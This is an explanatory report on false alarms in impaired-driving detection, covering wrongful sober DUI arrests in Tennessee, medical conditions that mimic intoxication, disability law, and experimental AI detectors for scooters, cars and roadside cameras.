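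Two former troopers blame pressure to make arrests. In a recording obtained by WSMV4, a Nashville television station, a captain told troopers to "arrest every DUI that you can get your hands on" and said that hard work could mean a hundred or more such arrests a year. Matt Perry, the head of the Highway Patrol, denies that there is a quota. If the former troopers are right, their supervisors were in effect lowering the threshold for an arrest without changing the roadside tests or their cut-offs.

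Perry also told state senators that his department reviews every arrest with a clean blood result and hasn't found one that a trooper shouldn't have made. Each time, he said, there were signs such as bloodshot eyes, slurred speech or a poor performance on the tests. He may be right about the law, since an officer can have probable cause to arrest someone who turns out to be sober. But troopers make arrests because of these signs, so reviewers who look for them will approve nearly every arrest and can't measure how often people who show them are sober.

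WSMV4 and InvestigateTV found that police had arrested sober drivers for DUI in at least 22 states (Ford, 2026, *Investigation finds sober drivers arrested for DUI in 22 states*). Moneywise names Alabama, Hawaii, Florida and Iowa among them. The list shows that the problem is widespread, but it doesn't include the rate of these arrests in any state.

Some of these drivers have won settlements. In November 2026, Tennessee agreed to pay $70,000 to Stephanie Fair, whom a trooper had stopped in 2024 for failing to move over for an emergency vehicle (Focal News, *Tennessee Highway Patrol to pay $70,000 to settle lawsuit from sober driver*, 2026). The trooper said he smelled alcohol, and he told a colleague that her eyes "were bouncing". Her blood contained no alcohol. In Colorado, Fort Collins agreed to pay $500,000 to Jesse Cunningham, who had stopped to help at a motorcycle crash in 2022. In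 his lawsuit, he said he repeatedly asked for a roadside breath test (Carscoops, *Colorado Cops Arrested A Sober Good Samaritan For DUI*). Officers arrested him instead, and his blood later tested negative for alcohol and impairing drugs.

### What a clean blood test leaves open

The Tennessee bureau objects to calling all these drivers sober. It says its screening does not detect some impairing substances, and that drugs are much harder to test for than alcohol. Cory McNeal, a police sergeant quoted in Mix 104.1's *Hundreds of DUI arrests in TN ended with no drugs or alcohol* (2026), said the number of negative results was not surprising. A drug may also have left the blood before the sample is taken. Some of the 2,547 drivers were probably impaired by something the laboratory missed, though nobody knows how many.

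Others may have been exhausted. Dawson and Reid (1997), in *Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment*, found that after 17 hours without sleep, volunteers did about as badly on a hand-eye coordination task as people with a BAC of 0.05 percent. An officer who concludes that such a driver is drunk is wrong, but may be right that the driver is unfit to drive. A blood test can expose only the mistake about alcohol, so the developer of a flag has to decide whether it should detect alcohol or unfitness to drive before anyone can count its errors.

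The records also undercount mistaken arrests. An unimpaired cannabis user who was wrongly arrested would not be among the 419 if their blood still contained THC from earlier use.

The 2.5 percent is the share of blood samples from arrested drivers that came back clean. It is not the false alarm rate, which is the share of tested sober drivers who are arrested. Suppose officers gave the roadside tests to 2,000 sober drivers in 2024 and arrested 419 of them. The false alarm rate would be 21 percent. If they tested 20,000 sober drivers and arrested the same number, it would be 2 percent. The arrest records fit either case because they don't include the sober drivers whom officers tested and released.

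Tennessee's 2.5 percent also isn't comparable with the 10 percent of flagged drivers in the San Diego field study who were under the limit. Nearly all of those drivers had drunk something, so Tennessee's count would not have included them.

### Illnesses that look like intoxication

The state's figures don't record who was ill or disabled. Jalopnik reports that an investigation by the television station Fox 17 found that many of the arrested drivers were older people, who were more likely to have trouble with the tests. *Three Men Sue Tennessee Highway Patrol Over DUI Arrests* (El-Yaouti, 2026) reports that one of the plaintiffs is a 70-year-old farmer who was driving in nearly 100-degree heat. Clinical research gives a better idea of which conditions interfere with which signs, although most of it used tasks that only resemble the roadside tests.

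Some people's eyes jerk naturally. *The Prevalence of Nystagmus* (Sarvananthan et al., 2009) estimated from a survey in Leicestershire, England, that about 24 people in 10,000 have nystagmus. The share among drivers is probably lower, since many of them see too poorly to drive. NHTSA tells officers to check, before they count any clues, for jerking while the eyes point straight ahead, pupils of different sizes and eyes that don't move together. These checks should catch the most obvious cases.

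Healthy eyes can jerk briefly when turned as far as they will go, so the officer has to see the jerking last for four seconds. Inner-ear disease can cause longer jerking, but usually in one direction whichever way the person looks, while with alcohol the direction changes with the gaze. A neurologist would notice the difference, but the six-clue score doesn't include it. Some epilepsy drugs cause the same kind of jerking as alcohol, even at a normal dose.

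In *Schultz v. State* (1995), a Maryland appeals court listed 38 possible causes of nystagmus other than alcohol, including influenza, eye strain and too much caffeine. Defense lawyers like the list, but it doesn't show how often any of these causes would produce four clues. Yoshizuka and colleagues found that very few healthy volunteers failed the eye test, so the common causes on the list can't often make someone fail.

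Poor balance is the larger problem because it is so common. NHTSA warns that in the original research, people over 65 and people with back, leg or inner-ear problems had difficulty with the walk-and-turn. For the one-leg stand, it adds people at least 50 pounds overweight. A man who is five feet nine would reach that point at about 219 pounds, which is a body mass index of 32. About 40 percent of American adults have an index of 30 or more. NHTSA's manual doesn't provide a different cut-off for any of these groups.

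*Successful 10-second one-legged stance performance predicts survival in middle-aged and older individuals* (Araújo et al., 2022) reports how many of 1,702 Brazilians could stand on one leg for ten seconds, given three attempts. The failure rate rose with age, from about 5 percent among those aged 51 to 55 to 37 percent at ages 66 to 70 and 54 percent at ages 71 to 75.

The roadside one-leg stand lasts 30 seconds. In *Normative Values for the Unipedal Stance Test with Eyes Open and Closed* (2007), Springer and colleagues found that people in their sixties managed about 27 seconds on average and people in their seventies about 15. Putting the foot down is one clue and the cut-off is two, but someone about to put a foot down has often already swayed or raised an arm, which can supply the second clue. About one in five licensed American drivers is 65 or older, so officers and cameras will observe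 drivers of this age every day.

Inner-ear trouble is also common. *Disorders of Balance and Vestibular Function in US Adults* (Agrawal et al., 2009) found that 35 percent of Americans aged 40 and over couldn't keep their balance on a foam pad with their eyes closed. That is harder than walking a line with open eyes, so the share who would fail a roadside test is surely smaller.

Parkinson's disease and multiple sclerosis each affect roughly a million Americans, but a diagnosis doesn't guarantee that someone will fail the walk-and-turn test. *Ten steps to identify atypical parkinsonism* (Abdo et al., 2006) found that about nine in ten people with ordinary Parkinson's disease could take ten heel-to-toe steps without stepping sideways, while most patients with rarer, related diseases could not. The walk-and-turn also counts arm movements and an incorrect turn as signs of impairment, and Parkinson's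 disease often makes turning difficult, so people with the disease would probably fail it more often than the ten-step test.

Multiple sclerosis can affect the eyes, the legs and speech at the same time. An officer normally has good reason to be more confident that a driver is intoxicated when the driver fails all three tests. But if one disease caused all three failures, the second and third add very little evidence.

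Slurred speech and slow answers are even less reliable signs of impairment. A stroke or brain injury can leave someone with slurred speech for life, and about 3 percent of American adults have had a stroke. Autistic people, about 2 percent of adults, may avoid eye contact, answer very literally or take longer to respond. Officers ask questions at the car window to find drivers who struggle to divide their attention, but some autistic people and people with brain injuries always have this difficulty. No published trial seems to have measured how often any of these groups fail the full roadside procedure.

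The Autopian describes a case that began with behavior of this kind. In 2021, Katie Slayton, a nurse who had worked 41 hours in three days, was collecting her son from daycare when a worker there told police that she seemed "off", was talking to herself and walking in circles. One officer said he couldn't smell alcohol. Slayton told the police she took Prozac, an antidepressant, and Adderall, a stimulant, for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. She became shaky during the roadside tests after officers took her son from her, and they arrested her. She got him back nine weeks later. Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder may explain what the worker saw, but exhaustion and fear could explain much of it too.

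Low blood sugar is different because it does make driving dangerous. A driver with diabetes whose blood sugar drops too far may be confused, sweaty, unsteady and slurring, and needs sugar quickly. The system is right to flag this driver and send a human. The harm comes if the person who responds has been told to expect a drunk driver and delays treatment by starting with the walk-and-turn test.

Most experiments on the tests avoided these complications. The San Diego cannabis trial and the study by Yoshizuka and colleagues both excluded people with significant medical conditions, so their false alarm rates come from people who have fewer reasons to fail than ordinary drivers.

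### How false flags concentrate

An overall false alarm rate can look acceptable while a small group gets a large part of the errors. Suppose that 2 percent of sober drivers have a condition that makes them fail a test 60 percent of the time, and that everybody else fails 5 percent of the time. These rates are invented. For 10,000 sober drivers:

| | With the condition | Everyone else | All |
|---|---|---|---|
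| Sober drivers | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| False alarm rate | 60% | 5% | 6.1% |
| False flags | 120 | 490 | 610 |
| Share of false flags | 20% | 80% | 100% |

The 2 percent of drivers with the condition receive about a fifth of all false flags, and each is 12 times as likely as another driver to get one. A person with the condition who passes the same camera on the way to work five days a week can expect three false flags a week, while other commuters get about one a month.

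Improving the system can make the imbalance worse. If the developer halves the false alarm rate for everyone else but leaves the small group's rate unchanged, the overall rate falls from 6.1 to about 3.7 percent, while the group's share of the false flags rises from a fifth to a third. Anyone who watches only the overall rate will see the improvement but miss the growing imbalance.

A flag is also much weaker evidence of drunkenness for someone in this group. Suppose that 2 percent of drivers in both groups are drunk and the test catches 80 percent of them. A failed test then raises the probability of drunkenness from 2 to 25 percent for most drivers, but only to 2.6 percent for those with the condition. Under the assumptions in the earlier examples, a brief check was justified only above about 4 percent, so a failed test wouldn't justify even a brief check for this group. If the condition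 and alcohol produce the same signs, raising the group's threshold wouldn't solve the problem, and the receiver would need a different kind of evidence.

### Mistaken arrest and disability law

Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 forbids public bodies, including police forces, from discriminating against people with disabilities. In *Jackson v. Town of Sanford* (1994), a federal court let a disability discrimination claim against the town go forward after police in Maine mistook the effects of a man's stroke for intoxication and arrested him for drunk driving.

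*Lewis v. Truitt* (1997), an Indiana case about a deaf man's arrest, required a plaintiff in such a case to prove that they had a disability, that the police knew or should have known about it, and that the police arrested them for lawful conduct related to it. In *Gohier v. Enright* (1999), an appeals court distinguished this kind of wrongful arrest from claims that police had grounds to arrest somebody but failed to make reasonable adjustments for a disability.

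Claims that police should have made adjustments for a person's disability have often failed. In *Hainze v. Richards* (2000), a federal appeals court held that Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act doesn't govern what officers do on the street before they have made the scene safe. In *Bircoll v. Miami-Dade County* (2007), another appeals court held that an officer didn't have to wait for an interpreter before giving roadside tests to a deaf driver who had trouble following the instructions. In *San Francisco v. Sheehan* (2015), the Supreme Court agreed to decide how the Act applies to arrests, then dismissed the question without answering it.

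The requirement that police "should have known" matters most when a camera flags a car, because an officer down the road knows only that the car drifted. The driver's claim becomes stronger if the officer gives her the walk-and-turn test after she explains that she has multiple sclerosis. A police force would probably remain responsible for how it uses a system it bought from a company, though the older cases all concern judgments made by people.

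The Justice Department gives officers more practical advice than the case law does. *Commonly Asked Questions About the Americans with Disabilities Act and Law Enforcement* says that a straight-line walking test won't work for someone whose disability causes an unsteady gait. It recommends a breath test as more accurate and less likely to lead to a false arrest.

### Cameras and unusual faces

A camera that watches the driver's face can introduce another error. The software usually finds points around the eyes and mouth, then calculates how far the eyelids have closed or where the driver is looking. A drooping eyelid can look like drowsiness, and if one eye turns outward, the software may place the driver's gaze on the wrong part of the road. In 2022, drivers in China with narrow eyes complained that their Xpeng cars had warned them about falling asleep when they were wide awake.

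Clinical studies confirm that the first step is less accurate for some people. *Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Populations* (Taati et al., 2019) found that software placed facial points less accurately on older adults with dementia than on healthy older adults. *Toward an Automatic System for Computer-Aided Assessment in Facial Palsy* (Guarin et al., 2020) found a similar problem with patients with partly paralyzed faces. Training the software on photographs of such patients reduced the errors.

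Neither study measured how often drivers were wrongly flagged. A small error in measuring an eyelid's position might make no difference, or it might push the same person over the threshold every day. To find out, a developer would have to test enough people with these conditions and report their results separately.

### Remedies and their costs

A breath test is the simplest remedy for false suspicions of drinking, because a bad knee doesn't affect breath alcohol. If a breath test wrongly fails 1 percent of sober drivers, whatever their health, about six of the 610 falsely flagged drivers in the table would also fail it. The small group would still make up a fifth of those, but that would be about one person instead of 120.

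Many of the Tennessee drivers never had this chance. Most police agencies in the middle of the state had stopped using breath testers, Jalopnik reports, and drivers filmed asking for a test didn't get one. The bureau said it preferred blood tests because breath tests detect only alcohol and aren't admissible in court. Those reasons justify taking blood as well, but not refusing a quick breath test that could clear someone before an arrest. Tennessee has since begun issuing breath testers, according to Carscoops.

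After a breath test reads zero, an officer who doesn't consider illness may suspect drugs and call for a drug recognition evaluation, which includes more balance tests. A driver with Parkinson's disease would then be wrongly suspected of drug use instead of drinking. The officer needs a third option, such as calling a medic or letting the driver phone someone who can confirm the condition.

Officers can also choose tests that the condition doesn't affect. Police who patrol lakes and rivers in the United States use a set of seated tests, because few people can balance well after hours on a boat. The set keeps the eye test and replaces the walking and standing tests with hand and finger tasks. This would help someone with a bad back more than someone with a tremor.

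Comparing a person's behavior with their own baseline, or how they usually behave, should work well for a permanent limp or a drooping eyelid but would work less well for conditions that come and go. Someone with multiple sclerosis can walk normally one month and badly the next, and low blood sugar is by definition a departure from normal. A car can collect baseline data on its owner, but a roadside camera usually records people it has no data on, and building baselines for them would require keeping records of where individuals drive.

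Disclosure can help, though it has its own risks. Tennessee drivers who need help communicating during a traffic stop can put a mark in the state's vehicle database to alert first responders. A 2026 law extended this to stuttering and other communication disorders, according to the Tennessee District Attorneys General Conference's *DUI News Issue 95* (2026). An officer who checks the database could know about a stutter before hearing it. But the mark concerns only communication, so it wouldn't explain a poor one-leg stand, and because it is attached to the vehicle, it may be wrong about the driver.

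This reduces the driver's privacy. A condition that only a doctor and family knew about becomes visible to every officer who looks up the car, including the many times when nobody suspects anything. Some people will also fear that a record of epilepsy or a stroke could lead the state to question their license. A car could store the same information on board and use it only to adjust its own flags, which would expose much less.

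Disclosure can even increase suspicion. Slayton explained her medication to the police, and an officer looking for signs of drug use could easily have taken the explanation as one. But people with balance disorders sometimes do drive drunk, and an officer who attributes everything to the disorder will miss them. After a disclosure, the officer should give less weight to the signs that the condition affects and look for evidence that the condition doesn't affect.

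None of these measures helps a driver whom police have already arrested. Fair's lawyer, Ben Raybin, told Focal News that Tennessee has no procedure for recovering legal fees or lost wages after a clean result. He has proposed that anyone whose blood test comes back at zero receive a fixed payment without having to sue. Because the tests can miss some drugs, as the bureau cautions, the state would pay some people who were impaired, but it would also take on a cost that now falls on the people its officers misjudge.

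Fair's $70,000 gives a rough idea of the harm a mistaken arrest can do. The earlier estimate put the harm from deaths at about $1,300 per impaired trip. On those figures, an arrest is worth making only if the driver is more than 98 percent likely to be impaired. That threshold is too strict, because an arrest may prevent many later impaired trips, and people who win settlements have probably suffered more than most people who are wrongly arrested. But a breath test takes a sober driver only a few minutes, so it makes sense to offer one before an arrest even if these figures are somewhat off.

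## Experiments with machines that detect impairment

Capuccini and Pai (2026), in *In-Ride Alcohol-Impairment Detection in E-Scooterists with False-Alarm Control*, built a detector that compares each ride with the same person's other rides and flags the rider once the signs of drinking are strong enough. A scooter rental company can record how its regular customers usually ride, whereas an officer at the roadside has seldom seen the driver sober. Capuccini and Pai also proved an upper limit on how often the detector flags sober riders, which the roadside tests have never had.

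The detector is meant to replace two cruder measures. Some rental companies give customers a reaction test in the app before they ride, but the test is easy to get around. Night bans stop everyone from renting, including people who are sober.

The data come from scooter rides on an indoor track in Sweden with a straight line, a slalom, a braking zone and a figure-eight. After practicing, volunteers rode the track twice sober, then twice at a target BAC of 0.05 percent and twice at 0.08 percent. The researchers confirmed their BAC with a breathalyzer before every trial. Thirty-three people took part, but the scooter's recorder sometimes ran out of memory, which left 141 usable rides by 25 people: 45 sober, 50 at the 0.05 percent target and 46 at the 0.08 percent target.

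### From sensor readings to an alarm

The scooter records seven signals 100 times a second: acceleration in three directions, rotation around three axes, and the position of the throttle lever. A filter removes most of the vibration. Every second, the detector analyzes the latest ten seconds of filtered data, called a window, so consecutive windows overlap by nine seconds.

For each signal, the detector calculates *permutation entropy*, a measure of irregularity. It takes five readings spaced a fraction of a second apart and notes only their order by size. Five readings can fall into 120 different orders. The detector counts how often each order occurs in the window and calculates:

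irregularity = −(sum of p × log p) / log 120

Here p is the share of each order. If the rider squeezes the throttle steadily, the same order keeps coming up and the result is near 0. If the throttle position jitters at random, all 120 orders are about equally common and the result is near 1.

The detector then subtracts the rider's average for that signal on other rides. This removes constant differences between riders, and nobody has to know which of those other rides were sober. A logistic regression, a standard formula for turning several measurements into a probability, converts the seven differences into a score between 0 and 1. Capuccini and Pai fitted the formula to other people's rides, for which they knew the rider's BAC.

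One strange window is weak evidence, so the alarm depends on a running average of the scores. The average starts as if the rider had already completed ten windows with a typical sober score:

running average = (sum of scores so far + 10 × typical sober score) / (number of windows so far + 10)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the typical sober score is 0.3 and the threshold is 0.6. If the first window gets the maximum score of 1, the running average rises only to 0.36. A rider who scores 0.8 in every window crosses the threshold at the 16th window. This happens 25 seconds into the ride because the first window takes ten seconds to fill.

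This design suits drunkenness, which is usually present from the start of a ride, but it would work badly for drowsiness or falling blood sugar. In the same example, someone who rode normally for 20 minutes and then began to score 0.8 would ride for another half hour before the alarm went off.

### Limiting false alarms over a whole ride

A detector that checks once a second has many chances to be wrong. If each check had a 2.3 percent chance of flagging a sober rider and the checks were independent, 30 checks would flag half of sober riders. The checks aren't independent because their windows overlap, so the real increase is smaller but still large. When Capuccini and Pai tested each window separately, flagging any score above 97.7 percent, they flagged 11 percent of the sober rides. They flagged only 2 percent when they applied the same cut-off to a single score for the whole ride.

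To avoid this problem, they reduce each ride to one number. They run the detector on a set of sober rides with the alarm switched off and record the highest running average that each ride reaches. These are the calibration rides. If there are K of them, the researchers sort the K peaks from lowest to highest and set the threshold at the peak with this rank:

rank = (K + 1) × (1 − accepted false alarm rate), rounded up

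A later ride sets off the alarm only if its peak is above the threshold, so limiting how often that happens limits false alarms over the whole ride. If the later ride is sober and resembles the calibration rides, its peak is equally likely to take any place when ranked with theirs. With 43 calibration rides and the threshold at their highest peak, such a ride sets off the alarm only if its peak ranks first out of 44. The probability of that is 1/44, or about 0.023, the strictest bound the experiment could test.

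The proof assumes that the rides are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them wouldn't change the probability of the results. It doesn't require the scores to follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution. Exchangeability fails if the calibration rides are on smooth floors and the later ride is on cobblestones, or if the later rides are much longer and so have more time to reach a high peak.

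A bound of 0.001 needs at least 999 sober calibration rides. With 999 rides, the formula gives a rank of 999, so the threshold is the highest peak. With 998, the rank still rounds up to 999, but there are only 998 peaks. A large rental company could easily collect enough rides. But a stricter bound raises the threshold, and nobody has measured how many drunk riders the detector would then miss.

The bound also holds only on average over the calibration sets a company might collect. A single detector's actual false alarm rate will be above 5 percent, more than twice the bound, if all 43 calibration rides stay below the level that 5 percent of sober rides exceed. If sober rides are independent, the probability of this is 0.95 to the power of 43, or about 11 percent.

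### What the scooter detector caught

At the 0.023 bound, the detector flagged 91 percent of rides at a BAC of 0.08 percent and 50 percent of those at 0.05 percent. Among the rides it flagged, the median time to the alarm was 25 seconds at 0.08 percent and 27 seconds at 0.05 percent. It also flagged one of the 45 sober rides, a false alarm rate with a margin of error from 0 to 7 percent.

Starting the average at the sober score helped a lot. Without that starting point, most alarms came after only ten seconds, but the detector caught 63 percent of rides at the higher level and 22 percent at the lower. Early fluctuations also increased the peaks of sober rides, which raised the threshold. A method that waited until the end of the ride caught 96 percent at the higher level but only 24 percent at the lower.

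Bayes' rule gives the predictive value on a street where every drunk rider has a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08 percent and everyone else is sober. The false alarm rate in the table is assumed to equal the bound.

| Share of riders who are drunk | Correct flags per 10,000 rides | False flags per 10,000 rides | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 455 | 219 | 68% |
| 1% | 91 | 228 | 29% |

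If the true false alarm rate were 7 percent, these predictive values would fall to 41 and 12 percent. Shared micromobility services, mostly scooters and bikes, recorded 312 million trips in Europe in 2025, according to Capuccini and Pai. At a false alarm rate of 2.3 percent, that many trips would produce about seven million false alarms a year.

The detector's reported false alarm rate is far lower than that of the San Diego police officers, who wrongly flagged 29 percent of drivers under the limit, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. Most of those drivers had been drinking, while the scooter study calculated its rate from people who had drunk nothing. If the limit is 0.08 percent and riders at 0.05 count as under it, the detector wrongly flagged about 26 of 95 rides, or 27 percent. By that measure, it was about as accurate as the officers for people under the limit and slightly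 worse for people over it. Whether the 25 flags at 0.05 percent were mistakes depends on what the rental company wants to detect.

Capuccini and Pai recommend mild responses to an alarm, such as a warning or a lower speed, and human review of anything with serious consequences for the rider. They write that an alarm indicates an unusual riding pattern and doesn't establish that anyone is drunk. Slowing down a sober rider's scooter does little harm, so even a predictive value of 29 percent might be acceptable.

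### From an indoor track to a city street

The volunteers were 26 years old on average and rode without traffic or bad weather, on a scooter that could go no faster than 7 km/h. On the street, older riders, higher speeds, traffic or bad weather might make sober riding more irregular or hide the effect of alcohol. New calibration rides from each city could restore the limit on false alarms, but not necessarily the 91 percent.

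The order of the rides is a more serious problem. Everyone rode sober first and drunk later, and there was no placebo group. By the later rides, people knew the track better and may have been tired or bored. The detector could have picked up some of these changes along with the effects of alcohol.

The personal averages also differed from those a company would have. For a sober ride in the experiment, the same person's other rides were mostly drunk. A company would have mostly sober rides from most customers, and no previous rides from a tourist renting for the first time. The average for a customer who regularly rides home from the pub would already include the effects of alcohol, so drunk rides might look normal.

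Capuccini and Pai suggest that companies could train and calibrate the detector on rides from times when few people are drunk, such as weekday mornings. The few drunk rides in such a sample would tend to raise the threshold, which would cause missed detections rather than false alarms. But sober riders late on Saturdays may be more tired than weekday commuters, and they ride in the dark, so the two groups aren't exchangeable. The limit on false alarms would therefore be least reliable at times like late Saturday, when the detector is most useful.

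The bound is also not guaranteed to hold for each group of riders separately, so the false alarms could still fall mostly on people with a medical condition. Subtracting each rider's average prevents this only if the condition affects their riding the same way every day.

The highest BAC in the experiment was low compared with those in fatal crashes. In Sweden, 8 of the 18 scooter riders killed between 2016 and 2024 had been drinking, and their median BAC was 0.18 percent, according to AlphaGalileo's *‘Drunk riding’ behind almost half of fatal electric scooter crashes in Sweden*. The detector would probably catch such riders more easily, but testing that would require very drunk volunteers to ride scooters.

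Both researchers list an affiliation with Voi, a scooter rental company that would benefit from an alternative to night bans. The researchers have published their data and code, so others can check the calculations, but a trial by an independent team on real streets would be much stronger evidence.

### Cameras and steering wheels

Most experiments with cars report a different measure, the *area under the curve* (AUC). This is the probability that a system gives a higher score to a randomly chosen drunk sample than to a randomly chosen sober one. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect system 1. The AUC doesn't give the false alarm rate at any particular threshold.

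*Leveraging driver vehicle and environment interaction* (Koch, Maritsch and colleagues, 2023) tested a system that detects alcohol using a camera that tracks the driver's eyes and head. Among 30 people in a driving simulator, the system had an AUC of 0.88 for detecting any alcohol and 0.79 for detecting a BAC above 0.05 percent. The study tested the system on drivers it hadn't been trained on, which earlier studies had generally not done.

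In *Moving Beyond the Simulator* (2025), Deuber, Langer and colleagues repeated the experiment with a real Volkswagen on a closed track in Switzerland. A camera of the kind car makers install recorded the driver, and the car supplied data on steering, pedals and motion. Every second, the system summarized the previous minute in 580 measurements and fed them into a logistic regression. With 31 drinkers, the AUC was 0.84 for detecting any alcohol and 0.80 for detecting a BAC above 0.05. The AUC was lower when the system used only the camera or only the vehicle data.

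At the standard threshold, the any-alcohol version wrongly flagged 28 percent of one-minute windows from sober drivers. The version for a BAC above 0.05 flagged 16 percent of windows from sober drivers and only 64 percent of windows from drivers above that level. A flag from the second version therefore multiplies the odds that a driver is over 0.05 by four. If 2 percent of drivers were over 0.05 and the rest were sober, about 8 percent of its flags would be correct. These error rates are for single windows, so if one flagged window were enough to trigger a warning, the false alarm rate for a whole trip would be higher.

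Deuber and colleagues controlled for ride order much better than the scooter study did. Twelve people drank a placebo, another 11 knew they were getting no alcohol, and both groups drove as many times as the drinkers. When the researchers added these sober drives to the training data, the AUC for any alcohol fell from 0.84 to 0.80, while the AUC for the higher level stayed the same. The fall is small and could be due to chance, but we would expect one if the original system had partly learned to tell early drives from late ones.

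*Is in-vehicle technology better than humans at identifying alcohol impairment* (2026), by Eichelberger, Brown and colleagues, makes the most direct comparison between machines and police officers. Thirty-six people drove a simulator sober and at four alcohol levels, from 0.055 to 0.100. A camera measured the drivers' eyes, and officers rated videos of the same people. The researchers then fitted one formula to the eye measurements and another to the officers' ratings.

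| Experiment | Setting | AUC, any alcohol | AUC, 0.05 percent | AUC, 0.08 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koch and colleagues, camera | Simulator | 0.88 | 0.79 | – |
| Deuber and colleagues, camera and vehicle data | Test track | 0.84 | 0.80 | – |
| Eichelberger and colleagues, camera | Simulator | – | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Eichelberger and colleagues, officers | Simulator | – | 0.75 | 0.64 |

The camera and the officers performed equally, and both did poorly at the legal limit. That test was hard because it meant telling drivers at 0.085 from drivers at 0.070, whose behavior probably differs little. The officers also couldn't smell the drivers' breath or question them, so the result doesn't mean that a camera matches an officer at a car window. Eichelberger and colleagues conclude that neither method would be accurate enough without further confirmation.

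*The relationship of measures of eye behavior and driving performance* (2025), an earlier paper apparently on the same 36 drivers, supports the use of personal baselines. Brown, Schmitt and colleagues report that eye measurements explained 36 percent of the variation in how much drivers drifted within the lane, while a model that allowed for differences between individuals explained 56 percent. Only narrower eye opening and more time spent looking at the middle of the road predicted alcohol at every level tested. A personal baseline could therefore help drivers with naturally narrow eyes, like those who complained about their Xpeng cars. Two of the researchers work for Seeing Machines, which made the camera.

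Because personal baselines reduce privacy, Deuber and colleagues deliberately avoided individual thresholds, and their system needs only the last 60 seconds of data.

Some studies report much higher accuracy than these results suggest. Devcich, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *How machine learning has been used to detect alcohol-induced driver impairment*, reviewed 26 studies and found a median accuracy of 89 percent. Most of the studies used simulators, and many had methodological problems. A system trained and tested on the same drivers can score well by recognizing how those particular people drive when drunk. Göbel, Peuckmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fusion of Driving Behavior and Monitoring System*, tested 23 people sober and drunk on separate days and reached 70 to 80 percent accuracy, which they call far too low for a product.

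*Classification of Driver Behaviour Using External Observation Techniques for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a camera system that watches other cars and raises an "Impaired Driver Ahead" alarm after a car changes sideways direction three times. Its developers tested this rule in controlled simulations. If the count keeps growing while the camera follows a car, a sober driver avoiding potholes will eventually reach three. The scooter method could fix this by basing the cut-off on the highest count each sober car reaches.

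### Telling alcohol from tiredness and illness

A system that detects unusual driving doesn't necessarily detect drinking. In *DUIncoder*, Zhou, Carballo and colleagues (2025) trained a system only on data from normal driving, which are far easier to collect than data from drunk driving. The system predicts what a normal driver would do and measures how far the real driver departs from that. But they assume that every driver is either normal or drunk, so a driver who swerves because of exhaustion or a stroke would count as drunk. A scooter detector trained only on weekday morning rides would have the same weakness.

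Researchers have to include more than one cause of impairment in an experiment to tell the causes apart. In *Classification of Fatigued and Drunk Driving Based on Decision Tree Methods*, a 2019 simulator study, 22 people drove alert, tired, and at BACs of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08 percent. One analysis separated alert from abnormal driving, and another separated tired from drunk driving, using speed and lane position on different curves. A car could use this distinction to choose a response, such as suggesting a rest to a tired driver.

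The most ambitious attempt is a US government program that also covers distraction. Brown, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) report in *NHTSA's DrIIVE Program* that software can detect alcohol, drowsiness and distraction and "to a large degree" tell them apart. In 2025, the University of Iowa, whose researchers took part in much of this work, still described distinguishing between these causes as a key step in improving the technology.

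Other experiments look for signs that tiredness or distraction might not produce. In *Beyond Breathalyzers*, Stent, Gideon and colleagues (2025) tested eye-movement tasks, similar to the police eye test, that a car could give using a camera before a trip. They compared 20 people who had been drinking with 31 who had not. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) describes an ongoing study of short recordings of drivers' speech, made before drinking and about half an hour after. But a stroke can affect both eye movements and speech, so neither test would reliably distinguish illness from alcohol.

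None of these experiments measured how often a system would misclassify an ill driver as drunk. Deuber and colleagues gave participants alcohol, so they had to exclude people whose health or medication made drinking unsafe. They expect their system to do worse with drivers who have eye problems. They also note that researchers have used similar one-minute windows to detect drowsiness and low blood sugar, so the signs of these conditions may overlap with those of drunkenness. Researchers could measure this overlap without giving anybody alcohol.

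## AI flags already in use: roads, schools and online services

The roadside camera in Devon and Cornwall has already flagged drivers on public roads. On the night of Friday, December 13, 2024, it monitored traffic in Tiverton, Devon, while officers waited nearby, according to Highways News' *Acusensus in world-first impaired driving detection trial*. The police can move the camera to places where they have intelligence about drink- or drug-driving. Geoff Collins of Acusensus says in Auto Express' *AI cameras that spot drunk drivers rolled out in the UK* that the company is trying to "replicate the policeman's nose", an experienced traffic officer's sense that something is wrong with a passing car.

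The flag has little legal effect. British police can stop any car, but they need a reason to suspect impairment before they can require roadside tests. So the flag mainly affects which cars officers look at. Dow writes that a human also examines all the footage the system flags.

### Four drivers charged

The police ran two live trials that December, detected four impaired-driving offenses and charged all four drivers, Highways News reports. The published accounts don't give the number of cars the system flagged or the number officers stopped. Collins called the early results "very encouraging" in Highways News' *Acusensus boss says initial automated impaired driving identification trial “encouraging”*, but the police hadn't yet released any data on the drivers' tests.

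Four charges aren't enough to calculate a predictive value without the number of stops. If officers stopped five flagged cars, 80 percent of the stops led to a charge, but if they stopped 100, only 4 percent did. Sensitivity can't be calculated either, because it depends on how many impaired drivers passed the camera without a flag.

Ordinary police work can find the same number of drivers. On one evening in December 2025, officers in South Devon stopped 87 vehicles in planned checks and arrested four people for drug driving, according to Devon & Cornwall Police's *Police urge drivers to stay sober or use public transport*. All 24 breath tests were negative. The police account doesn't mention an AI camera. If the camera team also needed about 87 stops to find its four drivers, the AI flags may not have helped.

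Other local figures give higher rates to compare the camera with. Dawlish Today reports that the force gave 10,775 breath tests in 2024 and that drivers failed or refused 1,404 of them, or 13 percent. At that rate, 31 tests would yield four positives. The Devon and Cornwall Police and Crime Commissioner's *Police and Crime Plan Priority* (2026) reports that 45 percent of the 1,245 drivers whom officers tested for drugs in the first half of 2025 had taken an illegal substance. At that rate, nine tests would yield four positives. Officers usually had some reason to test these drivers, so neither figure is a fair comparison for a camera that scores everybody. A fairer comparison would be the result of stopping unflagged cars on the same road on the same night, because even a camera that flagged cars at random could find some drunk drivers if the police put it near a pub.

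The four drivers were also a small part of the month's work for Devon & Cornwall Police, who made 284 arrests for drink- or drug-driving in December 2024. The public phoned in 227 reports of suspected drivers that month, but a camera could still be useful on a quiet road where nobody is likely to phone in a report.

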